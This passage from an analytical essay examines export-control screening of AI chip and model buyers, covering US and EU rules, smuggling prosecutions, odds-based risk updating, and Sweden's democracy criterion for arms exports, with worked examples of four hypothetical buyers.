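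The manufacturer also asks what the servers are for, and the ministry might answer in writing that it needs them to process residence permits. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an exporter can rely on such a statement unless there are "red flags", which it must investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on red flags, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Exporters also must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff not to ask customers about their plans.

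In this case the size of the order is a warning sign. A few servers could probably summarise several million files within weeks, so the manufacturer should ask why the ministry wants 50. The police might be planning to use the rest.

If the answers are satisfactory, the manufacturer applies for a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and an executive order gives them 90 days to decide it or send it to the president. They can approve the sale with conditions, for example that the ministry must not pass the servers on or let the police use them.

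Some export conditions are much easier to enforce than others. In January 2026 the US government began allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, as long as shipments stayed below half the number already bought for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that if Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000. Officials can check that limit against sales records, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found the H200 licence requirements difficult to enforce.

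After delivery, American officials may visit to check whether the servers are where the ministry said they would be. They make few of these visits, so most buyers never receive one.

### How American country groups work

The destination check relies on country groups, which look a little like the categories of a democracy index but are based on different criteria. Group A consists largely of members of four international arrangements that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and related goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Group D contains countries that worry American officials because of national security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo.

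The most trusted part of Group A includes India, Hungary and Turkey, all electoral autocracies according to V-Dem's data. India joined it in 2018, after entering three of the four export control arrangements and while its democracy scores were falling. Uruguay, a liberal democracy, is not in it and belongs to none of the four arrangements.

These groups make sense if the aim is to control weapons technology, because members of the arrangements have promised to run their own export controls. They are a poor guide to whether a police force will use a database for repression, so a seller would be wrong to treat them as a list of safe governments. The country groups in the withdrawn 2025 framework have the same problem.

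### Trusted buyers

A validated end user is a buyer that officials investigate once and then allow to receive certain goods at named sites without a separate licence for each order. In return, the buyer accepts inspections and keeps records. BIS started the programme in 2007 for factories in China, so from the beginning a well-checked buyer in a closed autocracy could be easier to supply than an unknown buyer elsewhere. BIS can withdraw the status, and in August 2025 it gave 120 days' notice that it would do so for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

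Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the two kinds of validated end user planned for AI data centres in the January 2025 framework. Both the owner and the operator of a data centre needed approval. They had to describe their dealings with governments and armed forces in the barred countries, and accept rules on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and auditing.

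Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries could apply to become universal validated end users. Approved companies could buy unlimited chips, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million chips could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and Poland, with at most 70,000 in each.

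A company from any country outside the barred group could become a national validated end user, but each approval covered only one country. Such a company could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House, while all the ordinary buyers in a middle-group country shared a cap of 50,000. An approved Malaysian company could therefore have bought more than six times as many chips as all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers combined. For companies that could afford the security and the lawyers, a good record mattered more than nationality.

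The framework is no longer in force, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has put similar customer checks and security requirements into individual licences and agreements with particular governments. When it authorised chips for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements". These countries would not have had the highest level of access under the Biden rule, so these deals also gave more weight to the terms of the sale than to the country's group. Private deals are harder for outsiders to compare than the terms of a published rule, and a government may never learn that it got worse terms than others.

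### Who owns the buyer?

A list of banned companies is easy to evade if they can buy through subsidiaries with other names. On September 30, 2025, BIS issued a rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, to stop this. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by organisations on the Entity List or the list of military end users. The Treasury already applied a similar test in its sanctions.

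The rule adds together the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 25%, their combined 55% brings the buyer under the restrictions, although neither owns half. If they own 30% and 19%, the buyer is not automatically covered. A smuggler who can find a cooperative, unlisted third shareholder can therefore avoid automatic coverage fairly easily.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a wider trade agreement with China. The suspension applied to buyers in every country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. During the suspension, the list restrictions apply only to the organisations and addresses on the lists, according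 to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. An exporter may still want to treat a listed company's subsidiary as a warning sign.

Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule* reports that BIS estimated the one-year suspension would save about 245 licence applications. BIS also estimates that each application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, so the suspension would save American exporters only about 120 hours in total. Finding out who owns each customer is probably a much larger burden, since many countries don't publish reliable company registers.

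### Human rights as a reason to refuse a licence

American officials can refuse an export licence on human rights grounds. For many years this policy applied to "crime control" goods, such as handcuffs and police equipment, and officials considered whether the destination country's government had violated human rights. In October 2020 they began considering human rights for almost all goods on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023).

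The Bureau of Industry and Security's current policy favours approving licences for crime control goods unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that somebody will use the goods to violate human rights. Officials apply the same policy to other goods that need a licence if the recipient could use them specifically for abuses. Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls* describes the change as a broader consideration of human rights. The change also shifted attention from the government's general record to how somebody could use the particular goods. The policy was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to a copy on CustomsMobile.

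For the Malaysian order, the reviewers could ask whether the ministry's police will have access to the servers and whether a court must approve their searches. A seller worried about the petitioners would have much the same questions. But the policy has no published scoring system, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same ministry, and reviewers may judge a government with powerful friends more leniently.

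The human rights policy also applies only to sales that need a licence. Under the exemptions listed in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Crime Control/Human Rights* (2002), exporters needed no licence to supply most crime control equipment to Australia, Japan, New Zealand or members of NATO. They could therefore supply such equipment to the Turkish police without a human rights review but needed a licence to supply the Swedish police, because Turkey was in NATO and Sweden was not yet.

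The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, targets surveillance more directly. It has special provisions for "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these, such as certain phone interception equipment, are listed and always need a licence to leave the EU.

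An exporter needs a licence for a cyber-surveillance item that isn't on the control list if national authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such a purpose through its own checks, it must inform the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. The regulation doesn't exempt sales to buyers in democracies from these rules.

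However, the definition doesn't cover every dangerous product. A general language model isn't specially designed for covert surveillance, even if a ministry could use it to find everyone who signed a petition. A European company that built a custom tool for searching intercepted messages would be much more likely to fall under the rule. An exporter can also avoid learning about a bad purpose by asking few questions, although the regulation encourages proper checks.

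### What reaches hosted access

Most of this procedure begins when something crosses a border. If the Malaysian ministry sends its files to a model on servers in Virginia and receives summaries, neither the chips nor the model weights leave the United States. Since 2009, BIS has treated renting out computing power mainly as a service, not an export, so a hosted customer usually needs no licence, and American officials never review the sale on human rights grounds.

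Chinese technology companies have used this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly by renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They probably preferred this to renting in the United States, where American intelligence agencies could have watched them more easily. BIS could have restricted such rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports, but historically had not.

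The November 2026 rule partly closed the gap by restricting chips for data centres that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, at one data centre or several linked ones, and the exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the rental. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the limit is about 760 such chips.

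A data centre that later starts renting this much to a Chinese company also needs a licence. One that was already doing so has 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, like those online shops use to suggest products. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, so this is a real end-user check for hosted computing. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, so a Malaysian ministry could rent the same chips to look for petitioners without the data centre needing a licence.

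The rule also removed the control list's only entry for model weights, which the 2025 framework had created for the most powerful closed models. Exporters still can't supply banned parties or weapons programmes, and the government can still impose restrictions by letter, as it did when it stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. But a sale of weights no longer ordinarily needs a licence, so a seller can't count on officials reviewing it. If the ministry had already received its servers under a licence, the seller could then send the weights over the internet.

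The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend BIS's powers to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. It has apparently not become law, which may be why the November rule still works through the sale and use of chips.

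EU law counts making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export, so sending them model weights could qualify if the model were a controlled item. It is less clear whether letting a ministry outside the EU type questions into a model hosted in Frankfurt would count as an export.

The AI company therefore has to do most of the checking for hosted access itself. It can ask the same questions as the chip exporter, and after the sale it can often compare the ministry's answers with what the ministry does.

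### How smugglers get past the checks

The largest known smuggling case involved a buyer with convincing paperwork. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company falsely claimed to be the end user, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

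The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, checked on its customer in August 2025, and its compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras filmed the broker Ting-Wei Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

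AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, so it ran for about two years. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

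A little arithmetic shows why dummies are so effective. If an inspector looks at a random sample of servers:

Chance of catching the fraud = 1 − (1 − share replaced by dummies × chance of recognising a dummy)^number inspected

If dummies have replaced a quarter of the servers, an inspector who always recognises a dummy has a 94% chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten. The chance falls to 22% if the inspector recognises only one dummy in ten. Counting all 2,107 boxes wouldn't help an inspector who couldn't recognise a dummy. Switching on ten servers of the inspector's choice would be a far better test.

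In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought chips for China. It had never completed a property deal, so a search of its business records should have raised a red flag. In Houston, prosecutors say a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Shipments in a Los Angeles case left the country with valid-looking paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore, when neither destination needed a licence. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, involving an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. The November rule generally requires a licence for all three countries, but a smuggler could presumably route chips through a country it doesn't name.

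Some of the alleged smugglers worked inside the companies that should have stopped them. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports. The prosecutors described the central figure as a senior Nvidia manager, someone who would know which answers the compliance team expects. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

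The first sale may be domestic rather than an export. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A manufacturer selling to an address in California has less reason to ask where the chips will end up than one selling abroad. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

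A democracy score would have been little help in these cases. Taiwan is securely in V-Dem's top category, and any American seller screening buyers by country would presumably approve American ones. The problem was that the chips were then passed on to others, and people lied about where they were going.

### Too few inspectors, and buyers who say no

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They pointed out that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, who also had to check thousands of other products. The wide range of the estimate is a sign that few shipments are verified.

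More inspectors would catch more smugglers, but they can visit a foreign site only if its government lets them in. China had long delayed many American checks. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could put a buyer on the Unverified List if the buyer's government prevented a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days. China then allowed more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. The threat worked because those companies wanted to keep buying American goods and their government had an interest in helping them.

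An interior ministry is harder to pressure. It may keep secret files in the same building as the servers, and US officials might be reluctant to blacklist part of a friendly government. A private AI company has even less power to demand entry. It can include a right of inspection in the contract, but if the ministry turns the inspectors away, the company can only stop updates and support or go to court.

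Even a cooperative ministry couldn't prove that it had kept model weights to itself. Inspectors can count chips to check that none have been moved, but a ministry that gave the police a copy of the weights would still have its own copy to show them. The end-user check on weights therefore depends almost entirely on what the seller learns before delivery. This is some reason to use a country score after all, since courts and a free press in a high-scoring country might expose a ministry that broke its promise.

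### The two screens compared

| | Country score | End-user screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Almost nothing for each sale | Staff time for every buyer, plus inspections |
| Speed | Minutes | Hours for a simple search, months for a contested licence |
| Openness to challenge | Published methods, but one buyer can't change the score | A buyer can answer questions, but may not see the evidence against it |
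| Evidence needed | None about the buyer | Ownership, purpose, past conduct and use after delivery |
| Typical wrong admission | An abusive agency in a high-scoring country | A buyer who lies well, or an honest one who later changes plans |
| Typical wrong refusal | A harmless buyer in a low-scoring country | A harmless buyer with poor records or a name like one on a list |

Using a country score is much cheaper and faster than screening each end user. The official estimate of half an hour for a licence application covers only submitting the form and leaves out the time it takes to find out who runs the buyer's data centre. End-user screening also favours large customers, whose compliance staff know how to fill in the forms, while a small hospital may give up.

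Refused buyers have limited ways to challenge either screen. V-Dem publishes its data and code, but the Malaysian ministry can't appeal against its country's score by showing that it has obeyed every court order. A company on the Entity List can ask for removal, and BIS estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours. But the officials who decide can add a name by majority vote and must agree unanimously to remove one, and they may rely on classified evidence. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. An AI company that does its own screening could easily be fairer by telling refused buyers the reason and letting them reply.

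Nobody has good error rates for end-user screening, because undiscovered smuggling looks the same as a successful check and exporters don't publish how many honest customers they turn away. The smuggling cases don't show that screening buyers works worse than screening countries. Either method would have let many of those buyers through, but only buyer checks could have revealed that a customer ordering supercomputers was an estate agent.

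The end-user procedure can also miss buyers who would use AI for repression, because officials designed most of it to find buyers who are hiding something, such as a Chinese customer buying through a Malaysian one. An interior ministry that spies on petitioners may have nothing to hide from the exporter. It gives its real name and address, it will keep the servers, and its country's law may allow everything it plans to do. It could pass every check on identity, ownership and diversion, and fail only if somebody asked what its police are allowed to search for and who can stop them.

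## Combining a country score with checks on the buyer

A country score alone can lead a seller to refuse a harmless hospital in a low-scoring country, and buyer checks alone can lead it to approve an abusive interior ministry. Using both should reduce these errors, but the seller then has to decide how much the score counts when the two disagree.

### Five ways to use a low score

Automatic refusal gives the score the most weight. A buyer from a country below the cutoff is refused, whatever the checks would have found. The rule costs almost nothing to run, and a sales director can't argue for an exception. It makes sense when no fact about the buyer could change the answer. For example, if the aim is to keep the balance of power in favour of democracies, a large Chinese data centre company should be refused even if it is honest. Automatic refusal also suits sales of model weights in a country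 where the police could take them from any hospital that bought them.

Under a presumption of refusal, the seller refuses by default, but the buyer can overturn the refusal with evidence. This suits the risk of repression, which varies greatly between buyers in the same country. A residence permit office, for example, could show that it runs its own computers and that the police need a court order to search them. The seller should publish what evidence it will accept, because otherwise the exceptions will probably go to the richest customers.

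A cap on quantity works for harms that grow with the size of the sale. It is useful against diversion and for limiting an autocracy's military computing power, because a few smuggled chips matter far less than 50,000. It doesn't protect the petitioners, since a handful of servers can search all the ministry's files. It also makes no sense for model weights, because a buyer who has one copy can make more.

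A low score can also simply trigger closer checks. This is a sensible way to ration staff time when the seller hosts the model and can correct a mistake later. But a high score shouldn't exempt a buyer from basic checks, as it did for many customers of the spyware maker NSO.

The weakest way to use a country score is as background information that a reviewer reads along with everything else. That is enough for terrorism and ordinary crime, which depend little on how a country is governed. For other harms it is risky, because nobody can audit how much the score counted. A company could let the score decide the outcome for a small customer and ignore it for a large one.

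### Updating the score with evidence about the buyer

If the seller can put a rough number on the risk of misuse, it can start with an estimate based on the country score and adjust it for what it learns about the buyer. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9.

- Likelihood ratio = chance of this result from a buyer who would misuse the system / chance of it from one who wouldn't
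- New odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio
- New risk = new odds/(1 + new odds)

Suppose 90% of harmless buyers pass the checks, but only 18% of those who would misuse the system do. The likelihood ratio for passing is 0.18/0.90, or 1/5, so a pass divides the odds of misuse by five. If a buyer from a low-scoring country has a 10% risk of misuse before the checks, passing them lowers the odds from 1/9 to 1/45, a risk of about 2%.

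Suppose serious warning signs are ten times as common among misusers as among harmless buyers. A buyer from a high-scoring country who starts at a 2% risk and shows these signs has odds of misuse of 1/49 × 10 = 10/49, or a risk of about 17%. The buyer from the better-governed country is now nearly eight times as risky as the other one.

If 10 of 100 buyers from the low-scoring country would misuse the system, refusing all 100 keeps out those 10 but also turns away 90 harmless buyers. If the seller instead checks each buyer and sells only to those with a clean result, 81 harmless buyers and about 2 misusers get the system.

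Nobody knows these percentages, but the spyware inventory gives a rough idea of how much the odds of misuse differ between categories of country. The odds were about 1.6 times as high for autocracies as for democracies on the strict count of misuse, and 3.9 times as high with doubtful cases included. For closed autocracies compared with liberal democracies, they were 4 times as high on the strict count and about 10 times as high on the looser one, though each group had only 13 or 14 buyers. In the example, the odds at 10% are 5.4 times the odds at 2%. A clean result with a ratio of 1/5 would therefore more than cancel the average difference between an autocracy and a democracy, and might cancel the difference between a closed autocracy and a liberal democracy.

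That is only true if the checks can tell good buyers from bad ones. Suppose misusers learn which answers the seller wants, and 80% of them also get a clean result. The ratio is then 0.80/0.90, and a clean result lowers the 10% risk only to 9%. The seller is then relying mostly on the country score, however much it spent on checking. Warning signs also become less useful, because they now appear for 20% of misusers and 10% of harmless buyers and so raise the risk from 10% to only 18%.

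Checks on the buyer can be weak evidence even when nobody lies. The interior ministry will pass a search of the sanctions lists whether or not it intends to look for petitioners, so a pass barely changes the odds that it does. The law on police access to its files is better evidence, and much harder for the ministry to fake.

The seller also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two clean results with a likelihood ratio of 1/5 each would cut a 10% risk to 0.4%, but only if they were independent. If both relied on the same forged ownership papers, the second would add nothing. Similarly, a reviewer should not treat the country's weak courts as a warning sign about the buyer if the country score already includes courts.

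### Sweden's democracy criterion for arms exports

Since April 2018, Sweden's arms export guidelines have combined a judgement about the buying country's democratic status with checks on the sale. According to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2024* (2025), no other country's arms export rules include a democracy criterion. Under the guidelines, "the weaker the democratic status the less scope for granting a licence", and grave deficiencies in that status are an obstacle to granting one.

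EU rules already required Sweden to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer would use the particular equipment for repression. The new criterion added an assessment of how democratic the country was. In its bill of October 2017, the Swedish Government justified this partly by repeating a parliamentary committee's argument that arming a seriously undemocratic state could look like political support for its rulers. A democracy score could be relevant to that concern even if it did not predict misuse.

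Sweden, home to V-Dem, chose not to tie its arms exports to any democracy index. Officials consider whether a country has democratic institutions, whether people can form and express opinions freely, and whether the state respects basic democratic principles, but they do not use a cutoff. The government suggested embassies, the EU, the United Nations and reputable research institutes as sources, but declined to fix the sources in advance. It also thought it impossible to draw a firm line between democracies and other states. Regeringskansliet's *Konsolidering av nationella och internationella riktlinjer för exportkontroll av krigsmateriel* (2018), a government paper on how to apply the rules, notes that an official inquiry had found subjective elements in every democracy index, and concludes that the democracy criterion suits case-by-case judgement.

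An "obstacle" to a sale can be unconditional or conditional. A United Nations arms embargo is unconditional and rules out the sale. Poor democratic status is conditional and creates a presumption of refusal, which security or defence interests can outweigh. The Regeringskansliet paper proposed first checking whether Sweden had any defence or security interest in the sale, then looking for grounds that could decide the case alone, and finally weighing everything else together. A case would end at the first refusal, which saves work, and an AI seller could use the same order.

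Sweden also checks the buyer and the goods. Only states and recipients authorised by a state can buy, and buyers normally have to sign an end-user certificate. Since 2022, inspectors have been able to visit some buyers of light weapons and count the weapons, though Sweden's established partner countries are exempt.

#### Sales that tested it

The United Arab Emirates was the largest buyer of Swedish arms in 2024, although V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy. It received two airborne radar systems worth more than 6 billion kronor, about a fifth of all Swedish arms exports that year. Sweden had sold it similar systems before the criterion existed, but the Emirates ordered these two afterwards, at the end of 2020. The sale may have been defensible if the criterion is meant to prevent repression, since a radar aircraft is little use for finding petitioners, but it is harder to defend if the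 aim is to avoid supporting undemocratic governments.

Turkey is a clearer test, because Sweden changed its decision on arms sales although Turkish democracy had not improved. Sweden stopped the sales after Turkey's 2019 offensive in Syria, but approved follow-on deliveries in 2022, after it had applied to join NATO and Turkey could have blocked the application. Svenneling, in *med anledning av regeringens proposition 2025/26:228*, a 2026 motion for the opposition Left Party, cites the head of the licensing agency as saying that Sweden probably wouldn't have approved sales to Turkey or Albania if it had not applied to NATO.

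The NATO application gave Sweden a reason to accept more risk, but it wasn't evidence that Turkey would misuse the weapons less. In the odds calculation, it counts toward the benefits of the sale and shouldn't change the estimate of misuse. An AI seller that assessed benefits and risk separately would at least have to write down that it was supplying a risky buyer because the sale was valuable.

Sweden's rules are also weak when a country becomes less democratic after the sale. Under the guidelines, officials should generally approve spare parts unless there is an unconditional obstacle. They should revoke a licence if such an obstacle arises, and normally also if the buyer goes to war or has armed unrest, but the guidelines do not list a loss of democracy as a reason. Thailand ordered Swedish Gripen fighter jets under a civilian government, the army seized power in 2014, and Sweden licensed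 about $100 million of further military equipment in 2016, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Sweden's proposed "Democracy Criterion" for arms exports*. The new criterion did not yet apply, but it might not have prevented those licences. A contract for hosted AI could allow the seller to suspend access after a coup.

#### Criticism from both sides

From the beginning, peace groups thought the rule was too weak. The Swedish peace organisation Svenska Freds objected in *No absolute prohibition for arms trade to non-democracies* (2017) that the wording was too vague to guarantee a ban. Its chairperson asked, "How high an obstacle?" The Swedish news site Dagens Arena has since argued that defence and security considerations have largely watered down the criterion. The foreign minister replied that officials assess each case as a whole.

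According to Svenneling, 32% of Swedish arms exports from 2021 to 2025 went to non-democracies. A few large orders, such as the Emirati radars, can change that figure a lot, and it doesn't show how much Sweden would have sold without the rule. Other democracies sell to non-democracies too. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, found that eight leading arms-exporting democracies had supplied about two-thirds of the states that Freedom House rates Not Free.

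Some evidence suggests that Sweden was already stricter than other EU members. When an EU country considers a sale that another member has refused, it has to consult that member. The Regeringskansliet paper reports that from 2000 to 2015, other members consulted Sweden 84 times about its refusals, while Sweden consulted others once. No other member had such an imbalance. This supports weighing all the circumstances together, but it can't show that the democracy criterion worked, because Sweden introduced it after this period.

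Arms companies and business groups feared that labelling customers undemocratic would damage Sweden's much larger civilian trade with them. The Swedish Government answered that a refused country could never be sure why Sweden had said no. Leaving the reason unclear avoids some diplomatic embarrassment, but it gives up the openness of a published score.

In its May 2026 report *Ett modernt och anpassat regelverk för krigsmateriel*, the Swedish parliament's foreign affairs committee backed new arms export guidelines that keep the wording of the democracy criterion but favour cooperation with NATO allies. The Left and Green members wanted a ban on sales to undemocratic regimes. They also opposed joining an export agreement with France, Germany, Spain and Britain, whose rules are weaker, because companies could use it to get around the criterion. France and Germany generally don't block each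 other's exports when their own parts make up less than 20% of the product. AI sellers face a similar problem if another company builds their model into a police database and sells the system abroad.

### Four buyers

The three approaches give different results for an Indian hospital, a state-owned AI company in the Gulf, the Hungarian interior ministry and an American police force. Suppose the score-only gate admits every country that V-Dem classifies as a democracy. The buyer-only screen covers the usual export questions about identity, ownership, purpose and diversion. The combined screen also covers what the buyer is allowed to do with people's data.

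The combined screen starts with an estimate for each country. The estimates below are invented, but they follow the order of the countries on V-Dem's liberal component. The seller then adjusts the odds for the type of buyer, dividing them by 4 for a hospital, multiplying them by 2 for a state-owned AI company, and multiplying them by 4 for a police force or the ministry that runs one. As before, a clean result divides the odds by 5 and serious warning signs multiply them by 10.

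| Buyer | Risk from country alone | With type of buyer | After a clean result | After serious warning signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian hospital | 8% | 2% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Gulf state-owned AI company | 15% | 26% | 7% | 78% |
| Hungarian interior ministry | 7% | 23% | 6% | 75% |
| American police force | 4% | 14% | 3% | 63% |

If the seller accepts a risk of up to 20% for hosted access and 5% for weights, the decisions would be:

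| Buyer | Score-only gate | Buyer-only screen | Combined screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian hospital | Refuse | Sell | Sell after a light check |
| Gulf state-owned AI company | Refuse | Sell, with inspections | Offer hosted access if the result is clean, but no weights |
| Hungarian interior ministry | Refuse | Sell | Offer hosted access if the result is clean, but no weights |
| American police force | Sell | Sell | Sell if the result is clean |

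The hospital is the clearest case of a wrong refusal. V-Dem's category for India has very little bearing on whether a hospital should use AI to summarise patients' notes, and EIU's category would have allowed the sale. If the check found that some of the user accounts belonged to the police, the seller should repeat the assessment with the police as the buyer.

The Gulf company might show every inspector that its chips were still in the building. That would reassure an American official worried about chips reaching China, but it would not protect anyone the company's own government wanted to watch. The company may also host models for other customers, including the local interior ministry, so the seller would have to know who they were and be able to refuse them. A quantity cap would also make sense for a very large chip order.

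Hungary's interior ministry would probably pass the buyer-only screen. The combined screen could approve hosted access for processing residence permits if the police had no access to the system. Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election came too late for V-Dem's 2025 score, so the seller would also need to check the current government and law. Sweden's arms rules, by contrast, would presume approval, because under them sales to EU members face no foreign policy obstacle.

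An American police force might get no scrutiny under the other two methods, since its country passes and a domestic sale isn't an export. Its estimated risk of 14% is within the limit for hosted access. But a check on the buyer could change the decision, because warning signs would raise the risk to 63%. The seller should ask, for example, whether officers may search for everyone who attended a protest, and whether anybody reviews their searches.

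By the same reasoning, a thorough check is a waste of money if its result couldn't change the decision. Neither result would push the hospital over the limit for hosted access, so a quick check is enough. Even a clean result wouldn't bring the Gulf company or the Hungarian ministry under the limit for weights. With these numbers, the same is true of any buyer whose risk starts above about 21%. The seller may as well refuse these buyers weights automatically and spend its time on those for whom a check could matter.

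### What a refusal costs

Refusing to sell to the hospital harms patients, and refusing a dangerous buyer can achieve less than it seems to because the buyer may find a substitute. An interior ministry, for example, can download and run strong open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek without anyone's permission.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry could do 100 units of harm with the seller's best model if nobody stopped it, and 80 with an open model. Refusing to hand over the weights would then prevent 20 units. But if the seller instead hosted the model and monitoring prevented half the harm, selling access would lead to 50 units and refusing would lead to 80, so refusing would make things worse.

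The argument should make a seller uneasy, because arms dealers have always justified sales by saying that somebody else would make them. It also assumes that the ministry would use the hosted model for spying, where the seller could see it. A careful ministry would process residence permits with the hosted model and search for petitioners with the open one. The sale might then reduce the permit backlog without making the petitioners any safer. The availability of substitutes is a better reason to supply a hospital than to supply the police.

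Chips are harder to replace than models, so refusing to sell them can have a larger effect, but it also gives the refused country more reason to develop its own. The Global Network Initiative warns in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* that blanket bans may speed up that development and provoke retaliation. The initiative brings together technology companies and human rights groups, and some of its members would lose sales under a ban. It recommends controlling particular uses instead of whole countries, but it also wants tighter controls on AI surveillance and censorship tools for countries with documented abuses. Together, these recommendations amount to a combined screen in which the country's record counts most for the most dangerous products.

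Substitutes may also become harder to get. On October 16, 2026, China published draft export controls that would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The draft does not target any particular country. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of the technologies concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a model on the supplier's computers.

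If China adopts the draft, a foreign ministry may find it harder to have a Chinese company install an advanced model in the ministry's own building, but it could still use models hosted in China. A refusal by an American seller would then have more effect on a ministry that insists on keeping its files at home than on one that is willing to send them to China. Neither China nor the United States can recall the open models that ministries have already downloaded.
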